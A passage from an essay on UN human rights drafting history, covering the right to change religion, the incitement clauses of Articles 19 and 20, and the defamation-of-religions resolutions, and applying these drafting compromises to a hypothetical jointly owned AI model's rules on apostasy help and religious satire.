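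| Text | Operative words | Binding? | How states adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Article 18 (1948) | "freedom to change his religion or belief" | No | 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 18 (1966) | "freedom to have or to adopt a religion or belief of his choice" | Yes, for states that join | The drafting committee approved the article unanimously in 1960 |
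| Declaration on religious intolerance, Article 1 (1981) | "freedom to have a religion or whatever belief of his choice" | No | Without a vote |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 14 (1989) | "freedom of thought, conscience and religion", with nothing about having, adopting or changing one | Yes, for states that join | Without a vote |

### 1948: leaving God out and keeping "change" in

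The UN's Commission on Human Rights drafted the Universal Declaration. In autumn 1948, the General Assembly's Third Committee, where every member state had a seat, went through the draft line by line. The draft's first article described human beings as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted to add that they were created in the image of God, while Belgium wanted to remove "by nature". Johannes Morsink's *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999) and Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New* (2001) describe how the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, argued for leaving out both God and nature. Believers could then find God in the article, and others could read it in their own way. Brazil withdrew its amendment and the committee deleted "by nature".

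That omission has caused little trouble since, because a government can stop torturing prisoners without deciding where human dignity comes from. The article on religion was harder to leave open, because a court with a convert before it must decide whether to punish them.

The commission's draft of that article included "freedom to change his religion or belief". Saudi Arabia proposed deleting the words. Its delegate, Jamil Baroody, objected that missionaries had often prepared the way for foreign political intervention. On 9 November the committee rejected the Saudi amendment by 22 votes to 12, with 8 abstentions. Saudi Arabia then asked for a roll-call vote on the words, which passed by 27 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1948). At least seven of the states that had voted to delete the words therefore did not vote against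 them in the roll-call.

The five opponents were Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and their reasons differed. Afghanistan's delegate appealed to the country's religious beliefs and reserved the right to follow Muslim law. Syria's delegate recalled French oppression under the mandate and accused France of continuing it in North Africa. Among other states with large Muslim populations, Turkey and Lebanon voted for the words and Iran abstained. India's delegate said that the new Indian constitution would protect the right to convert for the country's 40 million Muslims as for everyone else, and that accepting the Saudi proposal would have been a tragedy.

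Denmark's delegate, Bodil Begtrup, wanted the text short and general, since governments would interpret it differently anyway. She thought the opening words about freedom of thought, conscience and religion were enough, and feared that the clause on changing religion would prevent the representatives of some 300 million Muslims from supporting the Declaration.

The prediction was mostly wrong. When the whole Declaration came before the General Assembly on 10 December, Pakistan changed sides. Its foreign minister, Mohammed Zafrullah Khan, quoted the Koran on leaving people free to believe or disbelieve (United Nations, *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting*, 1948). He argued that Islam, as a missionary religion, had to allow other religions the same right to seek converts. Egypt's delegate still objected that people often changed religion under outside influence or for unworthy purposes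 such as getting a divorce (United Nations, 1948). But Egypt voted for the Declaration, as did Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

The eight abstentions came from six communist states, South Africa and Saudi Arabia (Holocaust Centre of New Zealand, *Human Rights*). KBIA (2018), an American public radio station, attributes the Saudi abstention mainly to the right to change religion. Saudi Arabia was the only Muslim-majority state to abstain, although Yemen did not vote. The explicit wording lost the Declaration very little support, perhaps because states knew it would not bind them.

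The complaint about missionaries had some basis. In *Religious Freedom and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2017), the historian Linde Lindkvist traces the emphasis on changing religion partly to Charles Malik, the Lebanese Christian philosopher who chaired the Third Committee, and to Protestant organisations concerned with protecting missions. In his speech, Khan supported the clause as written, which suggests that a Muslim government could accept it for its own reasons.

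### 1960: a vaguer verb for a binding treaty

The wording mattered more in the Covenant because it was a treaty. The commission first tried to balance the clause. Egypt proposed protecting the freedom "to maintain or to change" one's religion, which would also cover people who wanted missionaries to leave them alone. JTA's *Human Rights Commission Approves Guarantee of Religious Freedom* (1952) reported that the commission accepted this unanimously. The commission also banned coercion and added a clause allowing states to restrict outward religious practice for listed reasons such as public order. The Egyptian delegate said that people in Egypt could change religion, but only after three conversations with a minister of the religion they wanted to leave.

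Saudi Arabia still objected to the draft when it reached the Third Committee in 1960. *Defaming the freedom of religion or belief* (van Schaik, 2022) reconstructs the debate from the UN records. Baroody, again speaking for Saudi Arabia, proposed deleting "to maintain or to change". He argued that the words were superfluous, favoured religions with large missionary organisations, and singled out religion although people can also change their thoughts and consciences. Delegates from Greece and Canada agreed that freedom of religion already included the right to change it, and Ghana preferred a general formula. Yugoslavia's delegate replied that if everyone believed this, there was no reason not to write it down. Pakistan's delegate warned that something could be lost by leaving out the detail, and nothing by including it. Liberia's delegate argued that someone who cannot change religion has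 had a religion imposed on them.

Seeking wording that both sides could accept, the Philippines and Brazil proposed "freedom to have a religion of his choice". According to the United Nations' *Third Committee, 1026th Meeting* (1960), the French delegate immediately asked whether "choice" meant a right "to choose once and for all" or let people change their minds at any time. France would not vote for the new wording if it left this open, but would not oppose it if the change was only verbal.

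Baroody then told the committee that the right to "change, maintain and even renounce" a religion was already implicit in the article's first sentence, a statement that later became important. Saudi Arabia withdrew its amendment and supported the compromise, partly for a procedural reason. The committee would have voted on the Saudi amendment first because it was furthest from the original text. Baroody would have preferred to keep it in reserve and have the committee vote on the compromise first.

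Some delegates still wanted explicit wording, so Britain's Samuel Hoare proposed adding "or to adopt", which suggested movement from one religion to another without using the word "change". The committee accepted "to have a religion of his choice" by 67 votes to none, with 4 abstentions, and "or to adopt" by 54 to none, with 15 abstentions. It then approved the whole article unanimously. Because it never voted directly on "maintain or change", nobody knows whether a majority would have kept those words. Several delegates thought that imposing them on a reluctant minority by a narrow majority would be worse than accepting a weaker text.

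To reach unanimity, the other governments softened a binding rule to accommodate Saudi Arabia, which never accepted it. Van Schaik counted 173 states that had joined the Covenant by 2022, and Saudi Arabia was not among them. The softer wording applies to every state that joined. The compromise may still have helped to bring in other states that disliked the word "change" but did not lead the opposition. No record shows how many would have stayed out without it.

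### 1981 and 1989: a saving clause, then silence

The next text, a declaration on religious intolerance, took almost two decades. The General Assembly had asked for it in 1962, along with a convention that never appeared. When the committee discussed the draft declaration in 1973, the Dutch delegate expressed surprise that Saudi Arabia and the socialist countries seemed to agree completely. Governments with official religions and governments that promoted atheism had different reasons for disliking a right to change religion. Egypt had objected to the right in 1948, but in 1973 it told the United Nations that everyone had it.

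In March 1981, the commission approved a draft that kept "to have or to adopt" in the first article and included the right to "choose, manifest and change" one's religion in the preamble. Islamic states objected to both. *The Right of Everyone to Change his Religion or Belief* (1983) reports that the drafters then removed "or to adopt" from the article and the whole "choose, manifest and change" phrase from the preamble. Western delegations preferred this to deleting "change" alone, presumably because removing only that word would have looked like a decision to exclude it. Eastern European states had long wanted an explicit mention of atheism, but Islamic states would not accept one, so the drafters added "whatever" before "belief" instead.

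In return, those who wanted the right to change religion got a saving clause, a provision that protects rights found in other documents. Under Article 8, nothing in the Declaration restricts any right defined in the Universal Declaration or the human rights covenants. The clause grew out of a Dutch proposal in the commission, meant to stop governments from using the Declaration as an excuse to ignore rights it left out. Byelorussia offered a rival clause under which the Declaration would also not add to the Covenant. Both countries withdrew their proposals, but the Dutch one returned in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Declaration without a vote, although Iraq, on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, entered a reservation about anything that might conflict with Islamic law.

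The saving clause let each side claim it had lost nothing. Opponents had removed the right from the new text, while supporters could still point to the word "change" in the 1948 text. The clause also referred to two documents with different wording and left open which of them described the right correctly.

The Convention on the Rights of the Child left out even the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, which earlier drafts had given children. In 1986, Bangladesh told the working group that this freedom seemed to conflict with Islam and other major religions, in which children grow up in their parents' religion. The Holy See also pressed for parents' rights. The group worked by consensus, so a few determined delegations could keep the disputed words out. Under Article 14, which CRIN's *Article 14* reproduces, states are to respect the child's freedom of religion and the parents' right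 to guide the child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The article does not specify whether a fifteen-year-old may leave the family's religion. The reference to capacities suggests that the answer depends on age and maturity, and leaves each state to decide how.

### How the Human Rights Committee restored the right

In its 1993 *General comment No. 22*, the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the Covenant, interpreted the softened wording. It wrote that freedom to "have or to adopt" a religion "necessarily entails" the freedom to choose one, including the freedom to replace one's current religion with another or adopt atheistic views. The committee added that states may not use criminal penalties to make people keep their beliefs, and that no limitation on this inner freedom is allowed. This recovered the substance of the 1948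 clause, although the English text does not use the word "change". The Chinese version refers to the freedom to "maintain or change" a religion, the phrase delegates removed in 1960.

Most specialists accept this reading. Van Schaik counts among them Paul Taylor, Karl Josef Partsch, Richard Lillich and John Humphrey, who had led the UN's human rights secretariat. The Dutch lawyer Theo van Boven thought the change in wording was more psychological than substantial, because Muslim governments had the satisfaction of removing a word while individuals kept the right. Two UN rapporteurs also read the texts as protecting a right to leave a religion. The International Commission of Jurists' *A Primer on International Human Rights Law and Standards* (2019) lists the freedom to "adopt, change or renounce" a religion among the guarantees of international law.

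The legal scholar Malcolm Evans agrees that the committee's view has become generally accepted but finds the evidence "not wholly convincing", because the drafters expressly removed the precise words. Bahiyyih Tahzib thinks the Covenant leaves each state to decide whether the right exists. Van Schaik worries that a government could treat a person's first choice of religion as final, or treat birth into a religious family as that choice, and so wants to restore the word "change". The Bahá'í International Community's *Freedom to Believe* similarly criticises later texts for weakening the Declaration under pressure from dissenting states.

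The committee has the better argument about what the delegates meant in 1960. Brazil and the Philippines insisted that their wording fully implied the right to change religion, Britain agreed, and even Saudi Arabia recorded the same view. It is harder to claim that this settled anything for people who wanted to leave a religion, because general comments influence courts and lawyers but do not bind states. Van Schaik cites a 2017 survey that found twelve countries with the death penalty for leaving a religion. Nine of the twelve are absent from van Schaik's list of states outside the Covenant, which means they had joined it, some with reservations. Sudan has since repealed its law.

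Explicit wording might not have saved anyone either, but it would have made the execution harder to defend as consistent with the treaty. A government prepared to execute converts could have joined the treaty with a reservation, stayed out, or ignored the word "change" as it ignored the committee.

### The same four techniques in a model specification

The drafters used four techniques to handle the disagreement: a vaguer verb, silence, a saving clause and later interpretation. A joint AI project could use all of them. Suppose State A protects the right to leave a religion, State B punishes it, and State C allows it but restricts missionaries. A nurse in State B tells the jointly owned model that she no longer believes, and asks how to leave her religion formally and what might happen to her. State A proposes an explicit rule: "The model must help adults who want to change or leave their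 religion." Under this rule, the model would explain the procedure and warn her about the penalties, but State B rejects the rule.

A vaguer verb would change the rule to "The model must respect each user's freedom to have or adopt a religion of their choice." The nurse does not want to adopt a religion, so, as with the landlord sketch, her answer depends on who prepares the training examples. A's team would probably have the model answer her question, while B's might have it speak kindly about doubt and suggest that she see a religious scholar. Either team's model would fully help someone who wants to join B's main religion, because that person is plainly adopting one, so the neutral-sounding compromise reliably protects only people who change religion in a way B approves of.

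Silence means deleting the sentence and keeping a general commitment to religious freedom. Other parts of the specification then determine the answer. A default of helpfulness would lead the model to explain how to leave, but a rule against helping users break the law could stop it from drafting her declaration of departure, even if it could still tell her the penalty. A telephone company in B that offered the model to its customers could also instruct it to avoid the subject, unless the binding rules prevented this. The model would therefore tend to give A's preferred answer where deployers gave no contrary instructions, and B's preferred answer within B.

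A saving clause might read, "Nothing in these rules reduces any right in the Universal Declaration or the Covenant." The model has probably seen both documents in training, along with *General comment No. 22* and scholars' disagreements about it, and might well conclude that the nurse has a right to leave. But the clause only prevents the specification from taking rights away. It does not tell the model to help anyone use them, so B's graders could truthfully say that a polite refusal left her rights unchanged. For the clause to affect the model's behaviour, the developers would still have to decide what the cited documents require.

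Under later interpretation, the states would start with the vague rule and let a panel decide what it means. After complaints from users like the nurse, the panel might decide that freedom to adopt a religion includes freedom to leave one. The developers would then add examples and retrain the model. This could take weeks rather than the 27 years between the Covenant's adoption and the general comment, but the correction would come too late for the nurse if the model had already told her that leaving carried no penalty, or had sent her to an official who reported her.

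A treaty and a model differ in who applies the rule, as well as in speed. Both sides could accept the vague verb in 1960 because each government would apply it through its own courts and police. After 1993, a state that disagreed with the Human Rights Committee could carry on as before. In a joint project, a panel's ruling on the shared core would change what the model tells users in every member state, including B. B's negotiators could foresee this, so they would have less reason to accept a vague rule. They might demand to choose some of the panel's members or to keep the subject for B's national version.

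The UN dispute suggests one way to make vague wording less risky. When Baroody said that the right to renounce a religion was implicit, he gave later interpreters evidence that even the main opponent had accepted this right. Member states could create such evidence deliberately if each said how it would apply a vague rule to a set of example cases before approving it. If their answers conflicted, they would at least know before training the AI that they had not agreed.

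The delegates came close to a compromise that combined an explicit right to leave one's religion with limits on missionaries, but they never fully tested it. Much of the stated opposition to "change" was about missionaries. Greece had voted for the 1948 clause on the understanding that it did not permit unfair methods of conversion, and Cuba argued in 1960 that the Covenant's limitation clause would let states guard against missionary work with political aims. The draft also banned coercion, but the commission had made clear that this did not cover moral or intellectual persuasion. Missionaries could therefore continue to persuade, and nobody could tell whether Baroody would have accepted an explicit right to leave if the draft had stopped them.

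A joint project could offer B exactly that. The rule would forbid the model to urge anyone to join or leave a religion, and require it to answer factually when an adult asks how to leave one. A government that silences missionaries restricts their religious freedom, but a model has no religion to practise, so stopping it from preaching restricts no such freedom. C would probably accept the rule. If B still refused, the other owners would know that it objected to people leaving their religion, and that changing the verb was unlikely to settle the dispute.

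## Human rights drafting: the dispute over speech and incitement

In autumn 1961, a year after approving the article on religion, the General Assembly's Third Committee turned to speech. It had to decide when a state may restrict speech to protect other people, and when it must. The committee settled on two adjacent articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and lets states limit it for a few listed reasons. Article 20 obliges states to prohibit war propaganda, along with "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence".

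In the dispute over the landlord sketch, State A would cite Article 19 and State B would cite Article 20. State C, which bans only incitement, would believe it was complying with both articles.

### How a duty to prohibit joined a right to speak

In 1950, the UN's Commission on Human Rights considered two drafts of a ban on hateful propaganda, a Soviet one aimed at "fascist-Nazi views" and a French one aimed at incitement to violence and hatred. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission, opposed both on behalf of the United States. She warned that governments could "all too easily" describe criticism of public or religious authorities as incitement to hatred, according to the commission's *Summary record of the 174th meeting* (1950). Her example was Poland's defence of Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania against charges of violating human rights, in which Poland had cited peace treaties that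 let the three countries suppress fascism.

Lebanon's Charles Malik feared that a government could use the incitement clause to stop people preaching an unfamiliar religion. Yugoslavia's delegate answered that fascist ideas had led to the deaths of two million Yugoslavs, and that "public order", a phrase governments already used to justify restrictions, was also open to interpretation. René Cassin of France sought a middle course. France had passed a law against incitement just before the war, modelled on a Dutch one, and Cassin thought a legal text could distinguish a scholarly work on race from *Der Stürmer*, the Nazi newspaper that incited its readers to murder.

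The commission later agreed on a ban on advocacy of "hostility" that incited people to "hatred and violence". Many newly independent states had joined the UN by the time the Third Committee took up the text, starting with Article 19. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1961), includes an Indian amendment that would have let states restrict "attacks on founders of religions", a description that fits the landlord sketch fairly well. India withdrew it after informal talks. Supporters of wider limits argued that poorer countries lacked the powerful media of richer ones and could not get their own views heard. Opponents asked who would decide what counted as incitement. The committee rejected a Soviet amendment on war propaganda and racial discrimination by 42 votes to 25, with 23 abstentions, and then adopted Article 19 by 82 votes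 to 1, with 7 abstentions.

Several delegates had wanted as few restrictions as possible in Article 19 and suggested debating hatred under the article banning incitement instead. The committee placed the two articles side by side, as Chile had proposed. Sixteen states, including Brazil, Ghana, Indonesia, Poland and Saudi Arabia, then rewrote the ban, replacing the commission's "hatred and violence" with "discrimination, hostility or violence". Because "or" replaced "and", speech no longer had to incite violence to fall under the ban.

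The Soviet delegate said that states had to choose between the freedom to spread racial hatred and a ban on spreading it. The Congolese delegate compared the ban to laws against murder and theft, which also restrict individual liberty. Saudi Arabia's Jamil Baroody argued that big press agencies told ordinary people what to think. The British delegate called incitement to hostility "a completely subjective notion". Australia's delegate had looked up "hostility" in the dictionary and found it could mean unfriendliness or even contrariness, so the ban might cover a mere difference of view. Speaking for the Nordic states, Norway's delegate feared that the people the clause was supposed to protect could become its victims. India's delegate replied that national courts would interpret the clause.

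A separate vote kept the added words "discrimination, hostility or" by 43 to 21, with 19 abstentions. That was just over two thirds of the votes cast but barely half of the states taking part, so under a two-thirds rule the result would have depended on whether abstentions counted. The whole article passed by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions. The Soviet bloc and most of the newly independent states voted in favour. Most of the opponents were Western, but Japan, Turkey, Uruguay, Ecuador and the Federation of Malaya also voted against. France abstained and Israel voted in favour.

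A narrower ban would have divided the committee much less. Australia, Canada and France said they could have voted for the commission's draft. New Zealand could have accepted a rival text that covered only incitement to violence, and the United States had fewer objections to it than to the final text. Saudi Arabia had co-sponsored the rival text, and Baroody thought hostility was implicit in "hatred". Britain and the Nordic states would probably have objected anyway, since they did not think a human rights treaty should contain any prohibition. But the majority gave up considerable agreement to include two words that one of their main supporters considered redundant.

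The United States, one of the states outvoted on Article 20, ratified the Covenant three decades later, in 1992, with a reservation that the article does not require it to restrict speech protected by its own Constitution. In the dispute over religion, the majority had softened a clause for Saudi Arabia, which never joined. The UN Human Rights Committee (2011) later wrote that a state may not enter a general reservation to freedom of expression, so a government can opt out of the duty to ban speech more easily than the duty to allow it.

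### The test for limits

Article 19 lets a state limit expression only if the limit is provided by law, serves one of the listed aims and is necessary for that aim. Lawyers usually treat proportionality as part of the same test. State B could therefore stop a student theatre from performing the landlord sketch only if the ban passed this test.

B must first point to a law. A minister's phone call to the theatre would not be enough, nor would a statute so vague that the students could not have known they were breaking it. The Human Rights Committee adds that a state may not base a restriction on religious or customary law. *The international human rights consensus against “blasphemy” laws*, by the campaign End Blasphemy Laws, reproduces the passage.

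B must then choose an aim from the list, which contains the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. The honour of a religion is not on the list, so B would probably cite public order or morals. If it chose public order, it would have to show a real threat and explain why a milder measure, such as posting police at the theatre, would not be enough. The restriction must also be proportionate. B might be allowed to postpone a performance in a tense town, but almost certainly not to imprison the scriptwriter.

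According to the legal newsletter IRIS, the Human Rights Committee treats Articles 19 and 20 as complementary and wants the bans on hatred that Article 20 requires to meet the conditions of Article 19 as well. If a state bans a joke as incitement, the ban must still meet those conditions.

### "Defamation of religions", 1999 to 2010

Article 20 protects people from hatred, but in 1999 Pakistan asked the UN to protect a religion. It brought a resolution called "Defamation of Islam" to the Commission on Human Rights on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a group of mostly Muslim-majority states. Other commission members wanted the resolution to cover every faith, and the commission passed it without a vote under the title "Defamation of Religions". The resolution came back every year, and from 2001 the commission voted on it.

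| Year | Body and subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Commission on Human Rights, defamation of religions | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| 2005 | General Assembly, defamation of religions | 101 | 53 | 20 |
| 2006 | General Assembly, defamation of religions | 111 | 54 | 18 |
| 2007 | General Assembly, defamation of religions | 108 | 51 | 25 |
| 2009 | General Assembly, defamation of religions | 80 | 61 | 42 |
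| 2010 (March) | Human Rights Council, defamation of religions | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 2010 (December) | General Assembly, defamation of religions | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| 2011 | Human Rights Council, resolution 16/18 | No vote | | |
| 2023 | Human Rights Council, resolution 53/1 | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| 2024 | General Assembly, measures to combat Islamophobia | 115 | 0 | 44 |
| 2025 (April) | Human Rights Council, successor to 16/18 | No vote | | |
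| 2025 (December) | General Assembly, parallel text to 16/18 | No vote | | |
| 2026 (March) | Human Rights Council, successor to 16/18 | No vote | | |

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, *Combating defamation of religions* (2005), passed by almost two to one, a few months after a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later cited the "desperation and injustice" that Muslims felt about the cartoons when he asked the Assembly for a resolution, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution against defamation of religions* (2007).

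None of these texts was legally binding. Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, argued that ridicule of a religion could dehumanise its followers and had led to violence before, as with Nazi propaganda against the Jews. The EU's representative answered that human rights law should not protect belief systems. In 2008, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights noted that countries understood "defamation of religion" differently. USCIRF (2010), the US government's advisory commission on religious freedom, feared a "global blasphemy law" like the laws that Pakistan, Iran and Egypt used against minorities and dissidents.

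Support fell mostly because states in neither camp turned against the resolution. ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, reported that Mexico, Chile, Panama and Uruguay voted against it in the General Assembly for the first time in 2009, and that Argentina went from abstaining to voting no in 2010. The OIC still won, but by only three votes in the Council in March 2010.

### Consensus in 2011, and the split of 2023

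In March 2011, the OIC changed its approach and put forward resolution 16/18, against intolerance, discrimination and violence directed at "persons based on religion or belief". The Council passed it without a vote. Unlike the OIC's earlier resolutions, it did not mention defamation. It gave states an action plan that relied mainly on education, dialogue and public debate. The only speech the Council asked them to criminalise was incitement to imminent violence, a standard close to American law and narrower than Article 20. Elsewhere in the resolution, however, the Council condemned incitement to "discrimination, hostility or violence", the wider formula from 1961, so each side could quote a paragraph in its favour.

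Four months later, the Human Rights Committee took a clearer position in *General Comment No. 34*, its interpretation of Article 19. It said that bans on showing disrespect for a religion, "including blasphemy laws", are incompatible with the Covenant (UN News, 2011), except where Article 20 already covers the speech. States also may not use such laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine, according to Religion Clause's *New Interpretation of Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Rejects Blasphemy Laws* (2011). On this interpretation, B's ban on the sketch violates the Covenant. But the interpretation isn't binding, just as the committee's comment on religion isn't, and B never voted on it.

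The hardest case for the consensus on 16/18 came in summer 2023, after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Sweden. Pakistan asked for an urgent debate in the Council and, with the OIC, introduced resolution 53/1. Its title, "Countering religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence", used the words of Article 20. In it, the Council condemned every manifestation of religious hatred, "including" the recent desecrations of the Quran, and called for those responsible to be held accountable in line with human rights law (UNRIC's *Human Rights Council condemns the burning of the Quran*).

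Belgium asked for a vote on behalf of the Council's EU members (Ultes, *Urgent debate on Quran burning and key votes*, 2023). Hardly anyone defended the burnings, but opponents of the text objected to the word "including", which implied that burning the book always expressed hatred against people. Britain, which voted no with France, Germany and the United States, did not accept that attacks on religious texts or symbols were "by definition" advocacy of hatred (quoted in National Secular Society, *UN rights body votes in favour of banning Quran burnings*, 2023). Some European and American states thought that more negotiation could have produced a unanimous text (The Citizen, *UN rights council condemns Koran burnings*, 2023).

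The 2023 vote was 28 to 12, a much better result for the OIC than the 20 to 17 of 2010. The Council's membership had changed, and the burning of a Quran outside a mosque was more vivid than the abstract idea of defamation. But some of the gain probably came from the change in wording from "defamation" to "incitement". Argentina had turned against "defamation" in 2010, but it voted for the 2023 resolution on incitement.

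The Assembly had a similar argument in March 2024 over a resolution on Islamophobia. European states tried to remove a reference to desecration of the Quran and narrowly lost (UN News (2024)). The resolution then passed with no votes against and 44 abstentions. The more general text keeps passing without a vote. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a new version, *Combating intolerance, negative stereotyping and stigmatization* (2025), in April 2025, and the General Assembly adopted its own that December. The Council did so again at its session of February and March 2026, according to Freedom of Conscience (2026). Since 2011, states have repeatedly agreed on general wording about incitement but divided when someone proposed a specific example.

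### The Rabat test and the landlord sketch

The most detailed attempt to define the line between free speech and incitement is the Rabat Plan of Action. Experts drafted it after four regional workshops organised by the UN's human rights office and adopted it in Morocco in October 2012 (OHCHR, *Rabat Plan of Action*, 2012). No government voted on it. The plan sorts speech into three categories: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a lawsuit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, notes that criminal punishment is supposed to be a last resort.

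Faith4Rights (2022) sets out a six-part test, and speech must meet every part to be a crime. A court considers the social and political context, the speaker's position, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its extent (how public it was and how many people it reached), and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it could occur. Intent means a purpose to incite, and merely passing material on does not qualify (Media Defence's *Module 6*).

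The UN's human rights office has suggested that social media companies use the test on posts and images (OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages*). A company reviewing a post can at least see the account, the number of followers and the replies. When the drama student asks a model for the sketch, the model has none of this information because nothing has been posted yet.

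| Factor | What the model can tell | What a rule would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The general history of tension between groups, but perhaps not last week's riot or the student's town | That things are calm, unless someone with authority has told the model otherwise |
| Speaker | That the user claims to be a drama student | That the user has no special influence over a crowd |
| Intent | The stated purpose, and anything in the conversation that contradicts it | That the user is telling the truth |
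| Content and form | Nearly everything, because the model writes the sketch | Very little, though people may still read the same scene differently |
| Extent | Nothing certain, because nobody has performed the sketch | Either a single classroom or anyone with a phone |
| Likelihood | A rough guess, based on how rarely comic sketches lead to attacks | How much risk is enough to refuse |

The model can judge the original version of the sketch, in which the founder merely loses the argument, by its content alone. The sketch mocks the founder and doesn't urge anyone to do anything to the believers. Incitement requires all six factors, so the model can write the sketch without knowing anything else.

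In the version with the cheering audience, the scene shows a crowd driving believers out and invites applause for it, so the model has to consider more than the content. In a student theatre, the scene may be absurd comedy, as C thinks. If the same script were performed a week after a real expulsion, in the town where it happened, it could encourage another one. The model could ask where the performance will be, but it cannot check the answer.

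What the model does therefore depends on how the rule treats missing facts. If the model may refuse only when all six factors are clearly present, it will almost never refuse, because it can rarely establish the audience or the danger. A would welcome that result. If the model must refuse until the user has ruled out every danger, it will almost always refuse such scenes, which is close to what B wanted. The owners could agree unanimously on the wording of the six factors and still not have settled this dispute.

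B has a respectable argument for the stricter reading. Rabat's high threshold applies to crimes, and a refusal is not a criminal punishment. The student can still write the scene herself. A could answer with a debate from 1961, when eleven Latin American states wanted Article 19 to forbid prior censorship, so that a state could punish words only after someone had published them. Others replied that many countries needed to censor films in advance. The eleven withdrew their amendment, and Peru's delegate said that nobody could interpret the existing text as authorising prior censorship. A model's refusal also takes effect before the words exist. If most students in a country write with the same jointly owned model, its refusals begin to resemble the censorship that those states had in mind, and the student cannot appeal to a court.

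Extent is harder to assess when a model has many users. A court judges each speaker separately, but the model applies the same rule to every similar request. A rule that allows a student's harmless sketch for a class of thirty could also allow a thousand scripts for people organising a campaign against a minority. The model answering the student has access only to her conversation. The project's staff could look for such patterns across many conversations, with some loss of privacy for users.

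A workable rule might have the model write satire about religious figures without asking questions, and ask about the setting only when a scene shows violence against believers. The model would refuse if the user names a real community or gathering as the target. This rule favours A because it assumes calm conditions, an honest user and a small audience until something in the conversation suggests otherwise. Its advantage is that B can see those assumptions in the text and dispute them.

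### Whether a test of harm settled the dispute

On one account, the dispute ended in 2011, when the UN shifted its focus from what people may say about a religion to what speech is likely to do to its followers. The defamation resolutions have not returned, and the texts that replaced them pass without a vote. Parmar, a scholar of free speech law, calls the Rabat Plan "a critical turning point" in the subtitle of *The Rabat Plan of Action* (2015). Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General endorsed the plan in 2024 and repeated that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights. Critics of resolution 53/1 also made their case by defending the earlier settlement. Humanists International's *UN passes contested resolution condemning “desecration of sacred books and religious symbols”* (2023) accuses the sponsors of endangering a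 "longstanding consensus".

Others doubted from the start that there was much consensus. The American legal scholar Robert Blitt argued in 2011 that the concept of "defamation of religion" had survived, because its supporters could pursue the same aim in the language of incitement. The 2023 vote fits that prediction well. National laws have not followed the UN's wording either. Humanists UK counts 89 countries with blasphemy laws, more than 45% of the UN's members, and many of their governments let the annual resolution pass. This is not exactly hypocrisy, since Resolution 16/18 did not ask them to repeal anything, but it suggests that they gave up little by agreeing to the text.

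Some scholars also dispute the legal conclusion. *General Comment No. 34* allows blasphemy laws only where they prevent incitement, but *Justifying blasphemy laws* (2020) argues that some states could defend theirs as protecting public morals, which Article 19 lists as a legitimate aim. The argument has some force as a reading of the text but is much weaker as a way to settle a dispute between states. If each state's own morals can justify a ban, Article 19 permits both A's law and B's law, so it doesn't help the owners of a shared model choose between them.

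The sceptics have the better case, mainly because "likely to cause harm" can refer to harm to different people. Under Article 20, the harm is discrimination, hostility or violence against the group that a speaker attacks. B's officials remember believers rioting over a sketch that offended them. That danger is real, but the sketch did not incite anyone against believers. Under the Covenant, B's worry falls under public order in Article 19, where B would have to show that no milder measure would work. A rule that tells the model to refuse whatever is "likely to lead to violence" does not distinguish between these dangers. A could accept the rule to prevent attacks on minorities, while B accepted it to prevent riots by offended crowds. The group most willing to riot would then have the most say over what the model writes.

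A third kind of harm is the offence itself. During the 2024 debate, a speaker for the OIC sponsors rejected the European amendment because desecration of the Quran offends Muslims' sentiments, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. That reason applies even if no one is attacked. A state that holds it can sincerely use the language of harm, because it counts the insult as the injury, and no evidence about riots will change its position.

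Even so, the change was useful, because a state that argues from harm has to say what it expects to happen, and other states can check. In Denmark, a harm test gave politicians reasons to loosen the law and later to tighten it, which a dispute about the sacred could hardly have done. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, and in December 2023 it banned the improper treatment of religious texts in public, mainly because the government considered Quran burnings a threat to national security.

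The owners of a joint model could keep that benefit by specifying in the rule whom the violence must threaten. The model would refuse satire likely to lead people to attack believers, but would not refuse merely because believers might be offended or might riot. For riots, B could ask for a separate exception. It would announce publicly that tension in a particular town was dangerous, and for a few weeks the model would decline to write sketches about the founder for performance there. This resembles the Covenant's test, with a published rule, a listed aim and a limit on how far the restriction goes. The exception would also need a limit on renewals. If B alone could renew it every month and extend it to any town, B could soon have the national ban it first asked for, so the other owners would want a vote on each extension.

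## Human rights drafting: privacy, equality and the ways states opt out

An exception for riots would let B depart from a shared rule on terms the other owners had approved. Governments have decades of experience with such departures in human rights law, especially on family life, sexuality and surveillance. They join a treaty with reservations, write limits into the right itself, adopt a regional text with its own wording, or rely on a court that allows them some discretion. The owners of a joint model could use any of these methods when one government wants the model to identify the woman with the red banner, or another does not want it to advise the gay sixteen-year-old.

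### Reservations to the women's rights convention

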